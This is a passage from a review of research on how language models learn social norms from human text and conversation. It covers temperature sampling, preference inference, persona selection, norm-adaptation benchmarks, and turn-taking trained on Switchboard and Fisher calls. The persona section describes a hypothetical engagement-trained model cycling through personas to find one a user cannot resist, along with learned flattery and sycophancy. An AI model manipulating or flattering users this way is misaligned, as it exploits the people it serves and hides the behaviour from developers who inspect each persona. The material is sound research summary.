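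A model that only imitates people will be as tactful as they are on average. Suppose three people answer equally often and score 50, 60 and 70 for tact. A model that gives replies in the same proportions as they do will average 60, which is below the best of the three. To beat all three, it has to favour the replies that people give most often.

Developers can arrange this with a setting called temperature, $T$. Each reply's probability $p_i$ becomes

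$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the model's probabilities stay the same. Suppose 60% of people give reply A, 25% give B and 15% give C. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.36, 0.0625 and 0.0225. Dividing each by their sum, 0.445, gives about 81%, 14% and 5%. As the temperature approaches zero, the probability of reply A approaches 100%. Low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the people in the data. If A is the considerate reply, lowering the temperature makes the model considerate more often than people are.

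Zhang and colleagues tested the idea on chess, where skill is easy to measure. They trained small models to predict the next move in online chess games, capping the players' ratings at 1,000, 1,300 or 1,500 for each model. At a temperature close to zero, the models capped at 1,000 and 1,300 both played at about 1,500. Weak players make different blunders but agree more often on the sound move. Most of the improvement came from a few positions, presumably those where a blunder would have greatly hurt the player's chances.

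The model trained on players rated up to 1,500 didn't surpass them. The team's explanation is that stronger players play more alike, so there were fewer individual mistakes to cancel out. In a check of common positions, the stronger players' moves were less varied.

Speakers' mistakes can largely cancel out when they are independent. Abreu and colleagues created simulated experts who wrote about invented facts, and each expert was right about only 20% of them. A model trained on 100 such experts got more than 80% of the facts right when it always gave its most probable answer. The correct answer to a typical question was the most common one, because about 20 experts gave it while the other 80 gave many different wrong answers.

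A model can also outperform the best person it imitates without lowering the temperature, if people mostly talk about what they are good at. For example, a hospice nurse and a car mechanic might each give good advice 90% of the time on their own subject and 40% of the time on the other's, averaging 65% across the two. If the nurse writes 90% of the replies about grief and the mechanic writes 90% of those about brakes, a model that imitates both will give good advice 85% of the time on either subject.

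Abreu and colleagues prove a condition that two speakers $a$ and $b$ must meet for this to work:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_x(a) - r_x(b))\,(g(a \mid x) - g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

Here $r_x(a)$ is the quality of $a$'s replies in situation $x$, and $g(a \mid x)$ is the share of replies in that situation that come from $a$. The condition is that people tend to reply where they do better than others. The nurse and the mechanic meet it, since for both subjects the product is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

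The people who speak up in social situations are often poorly suited to respond. On the home repair forum, hot-tempered members wrote most of the replies to rude questions, and their replies did the most harm there. Patient members could have calmed things down, but they scrolled past without replying.

### When the commonest reply is a bad one

Chess blunders differ from player to player, but many social faults are the same in everyone. Suppose somebody shows friends a bad poem, and 60% say "I love it", 25% change the subject and 15% gently tell the truth. A model imitating them at a temperature of 0.5 will produce "I love it" 81% of the time and the gentle truth 5% of the time. The same arithmetic that makes a considerate reply more common also makes a common white lie more common. The lies don't cancel out because the friends all have the same reason for lying.

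Whether this counts as a fault depends on the situation. Many people would forgive a friend for it, but a poet about to pay for printing 500 copies needs the truth. Chess has no such disagreement, because the rules determine who won.

Lowering the temperature can also make kind replies less common, because temperature acts on particular words rather than their meaning. Suppose that 60% of people respond kindly to a friend's bad news, split evenly among six replies that start with different words. Another 25% all write the same two-word taunt, and 15% write the same dismissive remark. At a temperature of 0.5, the share of kind replies drops from 60% to about 41%, while the taunt's share rises from 25% to about 43%. Near zero, the model gives only the taunt, although most people were kind. Kind replies to bad news are probably more varied than taunts because they have to address the particular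 news, whereas people can reuse the same internet taunt anywhere.

Following the majority of speakers helps a model avoid slips that only a few people make, such as a misjudged joke or a moment of temper, but not habits that most people share. The model can also be wrong about what the majority does.

### What people do and what they endorse

To correct faults that people share, a developer would need to know which common habits people would stand by and which they regret, and the record of their behaviour isn't enough to determine this.

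Suppose a father shouts at his daughter whenever she comes home late. He may want a good relationship with her but keep losing his temper, or he may want to frighten her and usually succeed. Both explanations fit his behavior, but a wiser version of him would shout less under the first and more under the second.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that the problem is general. The paper divides the explanation of a person's behaviour $\pi$ into a reward function $R$, which describes what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns those wants into actions, so that $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores $R$ and produces $\pi$. More observation doesn't help, because the proof already assumes perfect knowledge of what the person would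 do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do, doesn't resolve this ambiguity either. For every pair $(p, R)$ there is an opposite pair $(-p, -R)$, in which the person wants exactly the reverse and always acts against those wants. It predicts the same behaviour and takes hardly any longer to describe. The explanation that people want exactly what they do and never make mistakes is even simpler, and it would mean that the father has nothing to regret. To rule out such explanations, an observer needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, beliefs about what people want or how they go wrong that observation alone can't supply.

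A model that only imitates people doesn't have to solve this problem, because it can copy the shouting without explaining it. Developers face the problem when they want the model to keep people's good habits and drop the others.

But recorded conversation contains more than shouting. The father who shouted at his daughter might text her the next morning, "Sorry about last night. I was worried and I took it out on you." His sister might tell him that he was too hard on the girl, and a stranger with the same problem might write to an advice column. Apologies, rebukes and advice all connect an action with someone's judgment of it, and the training data contains millions of them.

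Strictly speaking, they don't refute the proof. An apology is also behaviour, and a father who enjoyed frightening his daughter might apologise to keep her off her guard. Learning from the text message requires assuming that people usually mean their apologies. But this is a far smaller assumption than a complete theory of human wants, and people rely on it every day. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about who is being irrational, and take this as a sign that people share some normative assumptions. A model that can predict when someone will apologise, and for what, has learned a good part of that shared judgment.

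This solves much of the practical problem for open offences, such as insults, broken promises and lost tempers, but it works much less well for faults that nobody notices. When a white lie succeeds, the poet never finds out, so she doesn't complain and her friends don't apologise. The record therefore contains the least information about some of the faults that a low temperature makes more frequent.

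People's judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people assessed their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. On some forums, people rebuke the person who apologised.

A base model may learn that fathers regret shouting, but it will still predict the shouting, sometimes followed by the apology. Researchers can measure how much a model knows about norms, though making it act on them takes a further step.

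### Choosing one character out of many

On one influential view, that further step is choosing a speaker. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this view for Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in *The Persona Selection Model*. They credit the idea to several earlier writers. They propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas, or consistent characters, drawn from real people, fiction and stories about AI, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This is the character users talk to.

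On this view, training the Assistant on a reply to a message should make it more like the sort of character who would answer that message in that way. The same reply can therefore teach different things in different contexts. Marks and colleagues compare this to raising a child, who learns to bully if praised for bullying but learns to act if praised for playing a bully in a school play.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports a test of this with real online arguments. The researchers trained a base model on 24,000 Reddit replies selected for being both persuasive and toxic. When they added an instruction such as "Write a very mean and disrespectful response" to the training prompts, the finished model was less abusive. This wording worked better than a milder request for a harassing reply. Presumably the model learned to imitate someone who is mean when asked, which doesn't require being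 mean the rest of the time.

Evidence from inside the models also suggests that the personas come from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's average internal activity as it wrote as a rude character, then subtracted the average from when it wrote as a polite one. Adding this difference back while the model is writing makes its replies ruder. The team could extract such differences after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early versions still worked on the finished assistant. Fine-tuning on example replies later weakened the effect only for rudeness. The effects for malice and sycophancy weakened during preference training, even though preference training can also teach flattery.

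Pretraining alone doesn't make the chosen character appear. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) put a persona with the desired values into the training text from the start. At the end of pretraining, its model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a gap small enough to be chance. Most of the difference between the two models appeared only after later training.

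If persona selection is roughly right, the share of hostile talk in the training data matters less than the toy models suggest. It matters more whether the data contains enough examples of patient, honest and tactful people for later training to select such a character. A model also learns a persona's traits together, which can help or cause problems. For example, a model that learns to comfort people may also pick up other habits of people who comfort, including flattery.

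### Doubts about persona selection

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains. In one of their tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued an unfinished message from a user who was tossing a coin to decide which task to set. Heads meant an easy problem about dice, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, while across many such tests the base model was typically close to even. The model was writing the user's words, so later training must have changed more than how it writes the Assistant. The Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own.

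They also describe how a model rewarded for keeping users engaged might learn to switch between personas until it finds one that a particular user can't resist, perhaps a flirt for one person and a wise old teacher for another. None of these personas needs to have any interest in keeping people online, so a developer who examined each one separately would find nothing wrong.

Later training doesn't permanently settle which character a model plays either. Marks and colleagues cite work by Lu and colleagues in which emotional conversations caused models to drift away from the Assistant persona. Users most need the character to stay patient and sensible in those conversations. Training also affects personas unevenly. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) measured how strongly different personal attributes influenced several models' answers. In one model, fine-tuning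 strengthened the influence in 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task, but the differences linked to gender shrank in all three tasks.

Bostock (2026) raises a more fundamental objection in *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*. Bostock accepts that persona selection describes current assistants fairly well, but argues that it will fail for systems far more intelligent than people. The training data contains no examples of such a being, so heavy reinforcement learning would have to push the character beyond anything in the data, and the character wouldn't necessarily develop as a good person would. One commenter replied that the motives built up in earlier training would probably persist. Another pointed out that people who made themselves vastly more intelligent would have no examples to follow either.

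A popular AI assistant talks to millions of people in a day and may remember nothing about most of them the next morning. No human has been in that position, so ordinary conversation can't show how a considerate person would handle it. Marks and colleagues suggest writing new stories about AI characters who cope well with conditions such as having no lasting memory, and adding them to the training data.

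## Knowing social norms and acting on them

Language models are good at predicting what people consider appropriate in everyday situations. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 37 behaviours, such as belching, flirting and reading, in 15 situations, such as a bus, a church and a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States had each rated 50 of the 555 combinations from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate).

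The team asked language models to predict the average rating for each combination, and measured how far each prediction was from the real average. They scored each person by how far that person's own ratings were from the average. GPT-4.5 missed by 0.68 points on average and came closer than all 555 people. Because people could give only whole numbers, the team also rounded the models' predictions. After rounding, GPT-4.5 still beat 99.6% of the people, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat 98.7%, GPT-5 beat 97.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 beat 96.0%.

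### What the comparison with people shows

The models had an easier task than the people did, because the people were giving their own ratings and nobody had asked them to guess the average. Suppose ten people rate singing on a bus, five giving it a 2 and five a 6. The average is 4, so everyone misses it by two points. A model that answers 4 beats all ten, even if they all knew that opinion was divided.

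Strimling and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair, because people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they think the shared standard is. This is plausible for fighting in church but less so for bringing a dog into a bar, where a dog lover might give a high rating while knowing that other people mind. The team suggests also asking people to predict the average in future studies. For now, the result shows that models can predict the American consensus very well, but not that they can do so better than Americans. Models also learn from text by millions of people, whose individual errors can partly cancel out.

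Some of the mistakes were odd. GPT-4.5 predicted a rating of 3.0 for waving to a friend in one's own room, which people rated 7.7, though the other three models were roughly right. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro badly underrated reading in class. All four models were too strict about mumbling at the movies and too lenient about kissing there. The team speculates that "mumble" usually has negative connotations, although mumbling is the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Books and films may often show couples kissing at the movies but rarely show the people sitting behind them.

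When one model overrated a behaviour, the others tended to overrate it too, with correlations between their errors ranging from 0.29 to 0.60. Asking a second model whether something is rude is therefore a weaker check than asking a second person from a different background.

The study supports the claim that a program can learn such norms from text, without experiencing the situations they apply to. It can't show that the models learned them from ordinary conversation, because the companies haven't fully described the models' training data. A model could have learned that people shouldn't shout in church from a forum complaint, a novel, an etiquette guide or an account of the 1974 psychology study whose method the team borrowed.

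Conversation may be a poor source for some of these norms. People rarely mention a norm while following it. For example, someone speaking quietly is unlikely to point out that she isn't shouting. Norms are much more explicit in etiquette guides and complaints. To separate the effects of these sources, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without conversational text, then give them the same 555 questions.

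### Following a norm that nobody states

Knowing what most Americans think is of limited use in a group with its own customs. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) tested whether models adapt to such customs, using 38 invented group chats in which everyone follows an unstated norm. Each chat has about 27 messages, two or three of which demonstrate the norm. The model has to write the next message as a member of the group.

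In one chat, a group of economics students have just received their exam results. Toby has failed with 48, and Farah asks which part he messed up. Later, Farah learns she got 42 on a paper, and Elena asks whether Farah used the wrong discount factor. Then Elena finds that her own mark is 45, not 72, and the model has to reply. The hidden norm is to answer bad news with a practical question and no sympathy. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed by asking whether the marks for the separate parts had changed too. Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, failed because it began with sympathy: "That's rough, Elena. Looks like there was a glitch."

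Most people would find Qwen's reply polite, and Elena might not have minded it. It fails the test because the test measures adaptation to this group rather than good manners in general. Winiarek and colleagues report no scores for people, so it is unclear how many human newcomers would have left out the sympathy.

They also removed easy chats by giving an earlier Gemini model the final message without the demonstrations and dropping the chat if the model's reply already followed the norm. The remaining norms, such as not apologising for an obvious mistake or answering a yes/no question with only "yes" or "no", go against an assistant's usual habits. This selection makes low scores likely, so a score of 33% doesn't mean that a model breaks the norms of two thirds of real group chats.

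Each model wrote three replies per chat and passed a chat if at least two followed the norm. When told only to write the next message, the eight models passed 33.2% of the chats on average. Telling them to pay attention to the group's tone and habits didn't help (32.2%). Telling them that "there may be a repeated local pattern or norm", without saying what it was, raised the average to 46.1%.

| Model | Plain instruction | Told that a norm may exist |
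|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.8% | 84.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.4% | 81.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 36.8% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 34.2% | 36.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 28.9% | 36.8% |
| Gemma 3-27B | 21.1% | 31.6% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 36.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 23.7% | 23.7% |

Nearly all the improvement came from two models. Claude Fable 5 went from 18 chats to 31, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 14 to 32. The average of the other six rose only from about 30% to 34%.

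The two successful models could evidently work out the norm, since the hint didn't tell them what it was. Given the plain instruction and the same demonstrations, they often still replied in their usual way. When Winiarek and colleagues told models outright to find similar earlier messages and copy the pattern, scores could come close to the maximum. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in deciding that the group's habits should override the assistant's own, which a new employee would presumably do without being told.

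With only 38 chats, the scores are imprecise. The 95% interval for Claude Fable 5's plain score runs from 32% to 63%. Another concern is that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all the replies, including its own. When the team checked 100 judgments by hand, they agreed with 85. The judge was too strict more often than too lenient, passing 29% of these replies while the human checker passed 38%, so the scores may be several points too low. The large gains from the hint are probably real, because the main pattern also held when Claude Opus 4.8 did the judging.

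### Noticing that the group disapproves

People who miss a norm often learn about it from others' reactions. Two of the same researchers had studied this a month earlier in *SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026), which placed six models in 6,000 short group chats with three or four characters, all played by another model. The characters follow a hidden norm and show their disapproval when the tested model breaks it. They may send an eye-roll emoji, ignore the message, change the subject, object openly or mockingly repeat the message. The tested model can write, react with an emoji or stay silent.

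The researchers counted a response as repair if the model apologised, took back the remark or changed its tone within three turns. Claude Opus 4.7 did so after 84.3% of the reprimands and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%. The four open models ranged from 71.9% down to 57.6%. Models repaired after 80.4% of open objections but only 61.4% of mocking imitations. If someone writes "Congratulations on this wonderful achievement!" and two friends mockingly repeat it in capitals, a model may well think the friends are joining in the congratulations.

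It is easier for a model to back down once than to learn the norm. To test for learning, Jacniacki and Bilski counted how often the characters had demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it, then compared that count with the share of the model's later actions that broke it again. For the two strongest models, more demonstrations were associated with less frequent later breaches, with rank correlations of −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other four models showed no clear relationship.

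These correlations might partly reflect how easy each norm is for a model to follow. A model will tend to break an easy norm for the first time only after many demonstrations, and will seldom break it afterwards. That would produce a negative correlation even if the model learned nothing from the chat. However, the same should be true of the weaker models, and they showed no such pattern.

The study also paired norms with their opposites, to catch models that follow a norm only because it matches their usual behavior. Models followed the norm 99.3% of the time in groups that used first names, but only 64.3% in groups that used formal titles. A model that calls everyone by their first name will seem to have adapted perfectly to the first group but will be rude in the second. This habit could come from casual web text or from later training as a friendly assistant, and the experiment can't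 show which.

### Telling a norm from a quirk

Models may have already learned real norms, so Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) made up 48 arbitrary ones for *Reading the Room*. One required a lightning-bolt emoji in every message, and another replaced "and" with the invented word "drendal". Two AI agents that knew the rule discussed hard multiple-choice questions with a newcomer, a small model called Gemma-3 4B. If the newcomer broke the rule, the others answered only "No response", and it lost help that would have improved its answers.

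The newcomer began by watching and took part more and more over 50 questions. Even with a memory of the last ten discussions, it rarely picked up the rule. A much stronger Claude Sonnet model also did badly in this set-up.

The team then added a step, called a helper, in which a model rewrote the newcomer's message before sending it. The simplest helper edited the message to resemble earlier discussions, and followed the norm about 61% of the time. Other versions tried to state the rule first, or compared messages that had received answers with messages that hadn't. The helpers inserted a symbol fairly easily but almost never used the word "true" exactly twice. Some of the failures were therefore due to poor counting and are weak evidence about social skill.

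Another experiment gave individual agents harmless quirks that the group didn't enforce. In one case, the norm was to include the lightning bolt, and the quirks were a star symbol, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The helper concluded that every message had to contain all four. In general, the helpers that followed the norm best also copied the most quirks.

Wynn and colleagues compare this with research on children, who also copy pointless actions but do so less when copying has a drawback. They created a drawback for the models by limiting messages to 200 words and adding long-winded quirks, such as opening with a fourteen-line sonnet. Most helpers still copied the quirks. With the strongest helper, the newcomer's accuracy and compliance with the norm both fell by more than half.

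The newcomer was a small model, and few human groups have norms about lightning bolts. But the same confusion can arise with ordinary conversation. Suppose that everyone in an office greets the team before asking for something, and one popular colleague always ends with a joke about her cat. Only the greeting is a norm, but both appear regularly in the messages. The difference lies in how people react when someone leaves one out, and often they say nothing, so a model has no text to learn from.

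### Too much agreement and too little "uh-huh"

Some norms concern the form of a conversation more than its content. In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Spoken Human Conversations?*, Mayor, Bietti and Bangerter (2025) had GPT-4, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and two open models, Vicuna and Wayfarer, write telephone calls between strangers. They compared these with 200 real calls from Switchboard, a collection of recorded American conversations.

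In calls written by GPT-4 and Claude, each turn was much closer in meaning to the previous one than in real calls. Early in the conversation, their calls scored between 0.78 and 0.84 on a measure of this similarity, while real calls scored 0.57. The two open models scored much closer to people. As the calls went on, the similarity increased in GPT-4's and Claude's calls but fell slightly in real ones. In one set of GPT-4's calls, 24% of all turns began with "absolutely".

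The models also misused the small words that hold a conversation together. Mayor and colleagues counted "oh", "okay" and "uh-huh", although NTNU's *Why ChatGPT is bad at imitating people*, a university news article about the study, gives "so" and "well" as examples. People said "uh-huh" about once every 100 words. Even models instructed to use it said it at most about a seventh as often, and they often followed it with a long speech, where a person would have gone back to listening. Under the same instructions, Claude began 77% of its turns with "oh".

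People used "okay" when ending 83% of their calls, often as a polite way to start hanging up. The models almost never used it there. In some of the models' calls, strangers who had only been asked to discuss a set topic arranged to meet again.

When 340 people read longer excerpts, they judged 29% of the models' calls to be human, compared with 64% of the real calls. These are old models, and developers don't mainly train assistants to write both sides of a phone call. People don't miss "uh-huh" in a text chat, but it matters much more in speech, where it also has to be well timed.

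Later work suggests that some of the apparent mirroring comes from wordiness. Eberstadt (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap*, examined grammar in the everyday dialogues that Blevins and colleagues had used to study convergence. Instruction-trained models reused more of the other speaker's grammatical constructions than people did, while base models stayed close to the human level. But the instruction-trained models' replies also contained more constructions, which created more chances to match by accident. When replies contained the same number of constructions, instruction-trained models had about 40% lower odds of reusing a given construction than base models did.

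Models may also be less selective than people about whom they adapt to. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) describes simulated conversations between people of different rank, such as a school principal and a teacher. Most of the models adapted strongly to their partner's style in both roles, and rank made less difference than it does among people.

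### The objection that a model can't be ashamed

A deeper objection is that none of this amounts to having manners, because a model has nothing to lose by being rude. The philosopher Jacob Browning and the computer scientist Yann LeCun made this argument in *AI Chatbots Don't Care About Your Social Norms*, when Microsoft and Google had just added chatbots to their search engines. In their view, people are bound by norms, rather than merely conforming to them, because others punish violations. Someone who is rude on a first date doesn't get a second one. Someone caught in a lie feels ashamed, and people doubt everything else he says. These consequences make even selfish people watch what they say.

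Browning and LeCun argue that a chatbot conforms to norms only loosely and isn't bound by them, because it has no reputation of its own that it wants to protect. With a different prompt, it may produce abuse or conspiracy theories. They add that it may apologise without understanding why, even for a correct answer if the user insists it was wrong.

Browning and LeCun's claim is about what makes a speaker act on social knowledge. They grant that chatbots have an impressive, if superficial, knowledge of social life, so models' success at predicting American manners doesn't refute their claim.

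The SCENE results are more of a challenge, because models without any known capacity for shame backed down after most reprimands. But the reprimands in that test followed real breaches, so a model that apologised whenever it was criticised would have had a perfect repair rate. A better test would include undeserved criticism, where the right response is to stay polite and stand firm. The two strongest models also broke the norm less often after more demonstrations, which is harder to dismiss as automatic apology.

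The other experiments suggest that many failures have little to do with a lack of consequences. In LoSoNA, one sentence about a possible norm raised Claude Fable 5's score from 47.4% to 81.6% without any threat of embarrassment. In the experiment with arbitrary norms, newcomers who broke the rule lost useful help, but the models still couldn't tell which behaviour the group required. A defender of the objection could reply that fear of embarrassment is what makes people look for local norms. A nervous guest at a formal dinner, for example, needs no hint to watch which fork the others pick up. This is a reasonable account of why people pay attention to norms, but the LoSoNA result shows that a hint can also prompt that attention.

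Evidence from an actual forum at first seems to favour Browning and LeCun. *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?* (Zhang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared five communities on Moltbook, a site where AI agents post and comment, with similar ones on Reddit. When someone challenged a comment, its author came back to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit but only 1.2% of the time on Moltbook.

However, the few agents that did return often gave a proper correction or clarification. In a separate controlled test, the researchers found that an agent had to see the criticism itself, and that a notification was not enough. They attribute the gap mainly to how the site runs its agents rather than to what the models can do.

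The remaining objection is about reliability. People still fear losing friends or a job in situations that no teacher foresaw, including when someone is egging them on. A model has only what its training and instructions have given it, and none of these experiments tried to persuade a model to behave badly. The company, rather than the model, can be embarrassed, as xAI was when it apologised for Grok. Companies retrain their models after such scandals, but Browning and LeCun expect them always to lag behind, because they can't predict every way of saying the wrong thing. Public embarrassment also works best against offences that make the news. If a chatbot is a little too breezy with a widower, he may close the window without the company ever hearing about it.

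## Learning when to speak from recorded conversation

A reply can be too casual because of its timing as well as its wording. If a widower breaks off mid-sentence while talking about his wife, a listener who jumps in half a second later is rude, however kind her words are. This problem arises constantly for speech models, especially full-duplex ones, which listen and speak at the same time instead of waiting for their turn.

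### What speech contains and text leaves out

People mostly take turns to talk, and they switch quickly. *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) reviews research that found that gaps between turns cluster around a fifth of a second. That is too short for anyone to notice that a sentence has ended, think of an answer and start saying it, so listeners must predict the end of a turn while the other person is still talking.

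A silence within one person's turn is called a pause, and a silence between two people's turns is called a gap. A listener can't tell which one it is until somebody speaks. When people talk at the same time, sometimes one of them is interrupting, but often the listener is only making a backchannel, a short acknowledgement such as "uh-huh" that encourages the speaker to go on.

Written text teaches almost nothing about when to speak. A forum reply looks the same whether it took three seconds or three hours, and nobody can talk over a post. Even a transcript of speech loses most of the timing. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *SWITCHBOARD*, the user manual for a collection of phone calls, includes a sample call in which one caller says, "Okay Carol. So, air quality." The transcript has only a full stop between the two sentences, but the file of estimated word times shows a silence of 2.2 seconds.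 Shortly afterwards, the same caller's "Uh-huh" begins in the same hundredth of a second that Carol finishes a word.

### The Switchboard and Fisher phone calls

Recorded conversation is scarce, so researchers still rely heavily on two old collections of American phone calls. Texas Instruments recorded the first, Switchboard, in the early 1990s. *Switchboard-1 Release 2* (Godfrey and Holliman, 1993) lists about 2,400 calls between 543 people, totaling 260 hours.

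A computer gave a volunteer a topic, phoned a second volunteer who was willing to discuss it, and connected them. They could introduce themselves before the first caller pressed a button to start recording. Recording stopped after five or ten minutes at most, and most callers earned $5 per call. The roughly 70 topics included gardening, the federal budget and drug testing at work. The organisers looked for topics that would produce friendly disagreement and tried to avoid sensitive or personal ones. About nine in ten callers had a college education, and no two people talked to each other twice.

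The second collection, Fisher, is about ten times as large. *The Fisher Corpus* (Cieri, Miller and Walker, 2004) describes 16,454 calls collected in just over eleven months, averaging ten minutes and totaling 2,742 hours. Participants typically made one to three calls, mostly to strangers, about a topic that changed daily. They came from all the main dialect regions of the United States, with some Canadians and non-native speakers. The team wanted many voices and a wide vocabulary for training speech recognition, and accepted that this arrangement made the talk more formal.

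Neither collection is strictly ordinary conversation, because a research project paid people to make the calls. But nobody told them when to pause or say "uh-huh", and few people could keep up an artificial rhythm for ten minutes, so their timing was probably more natural than their choice of subject.

### Turning a call into instructions to speak or listen

In *Decoupling Turn-Taking from Semantics*, Li and Chu (2026) used both collections to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model. They wanted to use human calls to teach the model when to speak, and dialogues between people and chatbots to teach it what to say.

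Their model is always either speaking or listening. It produces timing tokens among the words of its replies, each meaning "keep listening", "start speaking", "keep speaking", "stop because I have finished" or "stop because the user interrupted". One program turns the user's speech into text for the model, and another reads the model's replies aloud.

Li and Chu convert a phone call into training examples in four steps:

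1. They treat one caller as the user and the other as the assistant, which is possible because the recordings keep the two voices on separate channels. The user's side goes through the speech recogniser that the finished system will use, mistakes included. The assistant's side comes from a human transcript.
2. They cut the call wherever either person starts or stops talking.
3. They label each piece as one of seven kinds of event.
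4. They apply a fixed rule that turns each event into timing tokens.

These are the rules for events that the user causes:

| Event | What the user does | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Turn change | Starts a turn after the assistant's | Listen |
| Continuation | Carries on talking | Keep listening |
| Pause | Falls silent, then carries on | Keep listening |
| Gap | Finishes, leaving a silence before the assistant's turn | Keep listening until its own turn starts |
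| Backchannel | Says "uh-huh" or similar while the assistant talks | Keep speaking |
| Butting in | Talks over the assistant but fails to take over | Keep speaking |
| Interruption | Talks over the assistant and takes over | Stop and listen |

Similar rules cover the assistant's own actions. For a backchannel, for example, the model should start speaking, say "uh-huh" and go back to listening.

Li and Chu label a silence as a pause or a gap in hindsight, based on who spoke next. A model in a live conversation has to predict which it is from the words so far. A silence after "I went to the doctor and" is probably a pause, while one after "I went to the doctor yesterday" could be either.

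### Weighting two sources of data

A model can predict most timing tokens correctly by assuming that nothing will change. In the Switchboard examples, only about 7% of all tokens tell the model to start or stop speaking. Li and Chu therefore correct the loss on timing tokens for how common each one is:

$$\ell = -\log \frac{\pi_y\, e^{f_y}}{\sum_v \pi_v\, e^{f_v}}$$

Here $y$ is the correct token, $f_y$ is the model's score for it and $\pi_y$ is its share of all timing tokens. The adjustment raises the scores of common tokens relative to rare ones, so the model must learn to give rare tokens higher scores. It applies only during training.

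Suppose people in a certain situation start speaking 30% of the time and keep listening 70% of the time, while the overall shares of these two tokens are 10% and 90%. With the ordinary loss, the model would keep listening. With the correction, it compares 0.3/0.1 = 3 with 0.7/0.9 ≈ 0.8 and starts speaking. The correction makes the model more likely to start speaking, which helps it say "uh-huh" but could also make it interrupt people.

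The complete loss also weights each token by its source:

$$L = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ is $\alpha$ for timing tokens from human calls and for reply words from chatbot dialogues. It is $1-\alpha$ for timing tokens from chatbot dialogues and for reply words from human calls. Li and Chu set $\alpha$ to 0.6, so the source meant to teach each skill counts 1.5 times as much as the other source for that skill. Reply words keep the ordinary loss, without the correction for rarity.

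They compared several mixtures of training text, all with the same total amount of text. The timing score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a model predicts the timing tokens in unseen phone calls without false alarms. The answer score, out of 100, comes from VoiceBench, which tests answers to spoken questions.

| Training data | Timing | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human calls only | 0.62 | 18.3 |
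| Chatbot dialogues only | 0.42 | 63.2 |
| Both, ordinary loss | 0.61 | 62.2 |
| Both, weighted and corrected loss | 0.65 | 62.1 |
| Dialogues written by GPT-4 Turbo | 0.34 | 53.6 |

Neither human calls nor chatbot dialogues were enough alone, even with a different speech recogniser that passed on the user's words one at a time. With that recogniser, the system scored 0.64 for timing and 19.7 for answers when trained only on human calls, and 0.39 and 54.6 when trained only on chatbot dialogues. With more training on both sources, the first system reached 64.8 for answers, almost the same as the original Qwen3-4B (64.9), so it had learned timing with very little loss of knowledge.

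The score of 18.3 is weak evidence about the social value of phone calls, because the VoiceBench questions in this comparison tested knowledge, reasoning and safety. Casual calls between strangers offer little practice at answering science questions. The calls might still be a good source of polite disagreement, but nobody measured that. The timing scores favour the human calls somewhat, because the test calls came from the same two collections as the training calls.

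### Copying the tempo of the training calls

Full-Duplex-Bench, an independent test of conversational timing, is a fairer check, and Li and Chu's model had mixed results on it. The model produced far more backchannels than Google's Gemini Live, and it took its turn at the right point 89% of the time, compared with Gemini Live's 66%. But when people in recorded conversations paused mid-turn, it started talking 65% of the time, compared with 31% for Gemini Live.

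An experiment at the chip company NVIDIA suggests that training on the phone calls can cause this impatience. *Full-Duplex Spoken Language Modeling with Discrete Diffusion* (Chen, Ku and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that drafts a whole block of a reply at once and then refines it. Every 80 milliseconds, a separate function determines whether the model should listen or should start, continue or stop speaking. The team trained this function on 120 hours of synthetic conversation and 70 hours from an internal conversation dataset, then trained another version with Fisher calls added.

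Adding Fisher cut the delay before a reply from 0.54 to 0.40 seconds, and the delay after an interruption from 0.69 to 0.24 seconds. It also made the model start talking during more pauses, up from 43% to 67% in recorded conversations and from 38% to 68% in synthetic ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that fast conversations teach a model to react to silence itself, while a model trained without them waits for better evidence that the speaker has finished.

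They see the same pattern in two other models trained on Fisher-style calls, Moshi and PersonaPlex. This is weaker evidence, because those models differ in many other ways and their scores vary from one paper to the next. Moshi talks during 98% of recorded pauses in the figures Chen and colleagues list, but only 53% in another team's.

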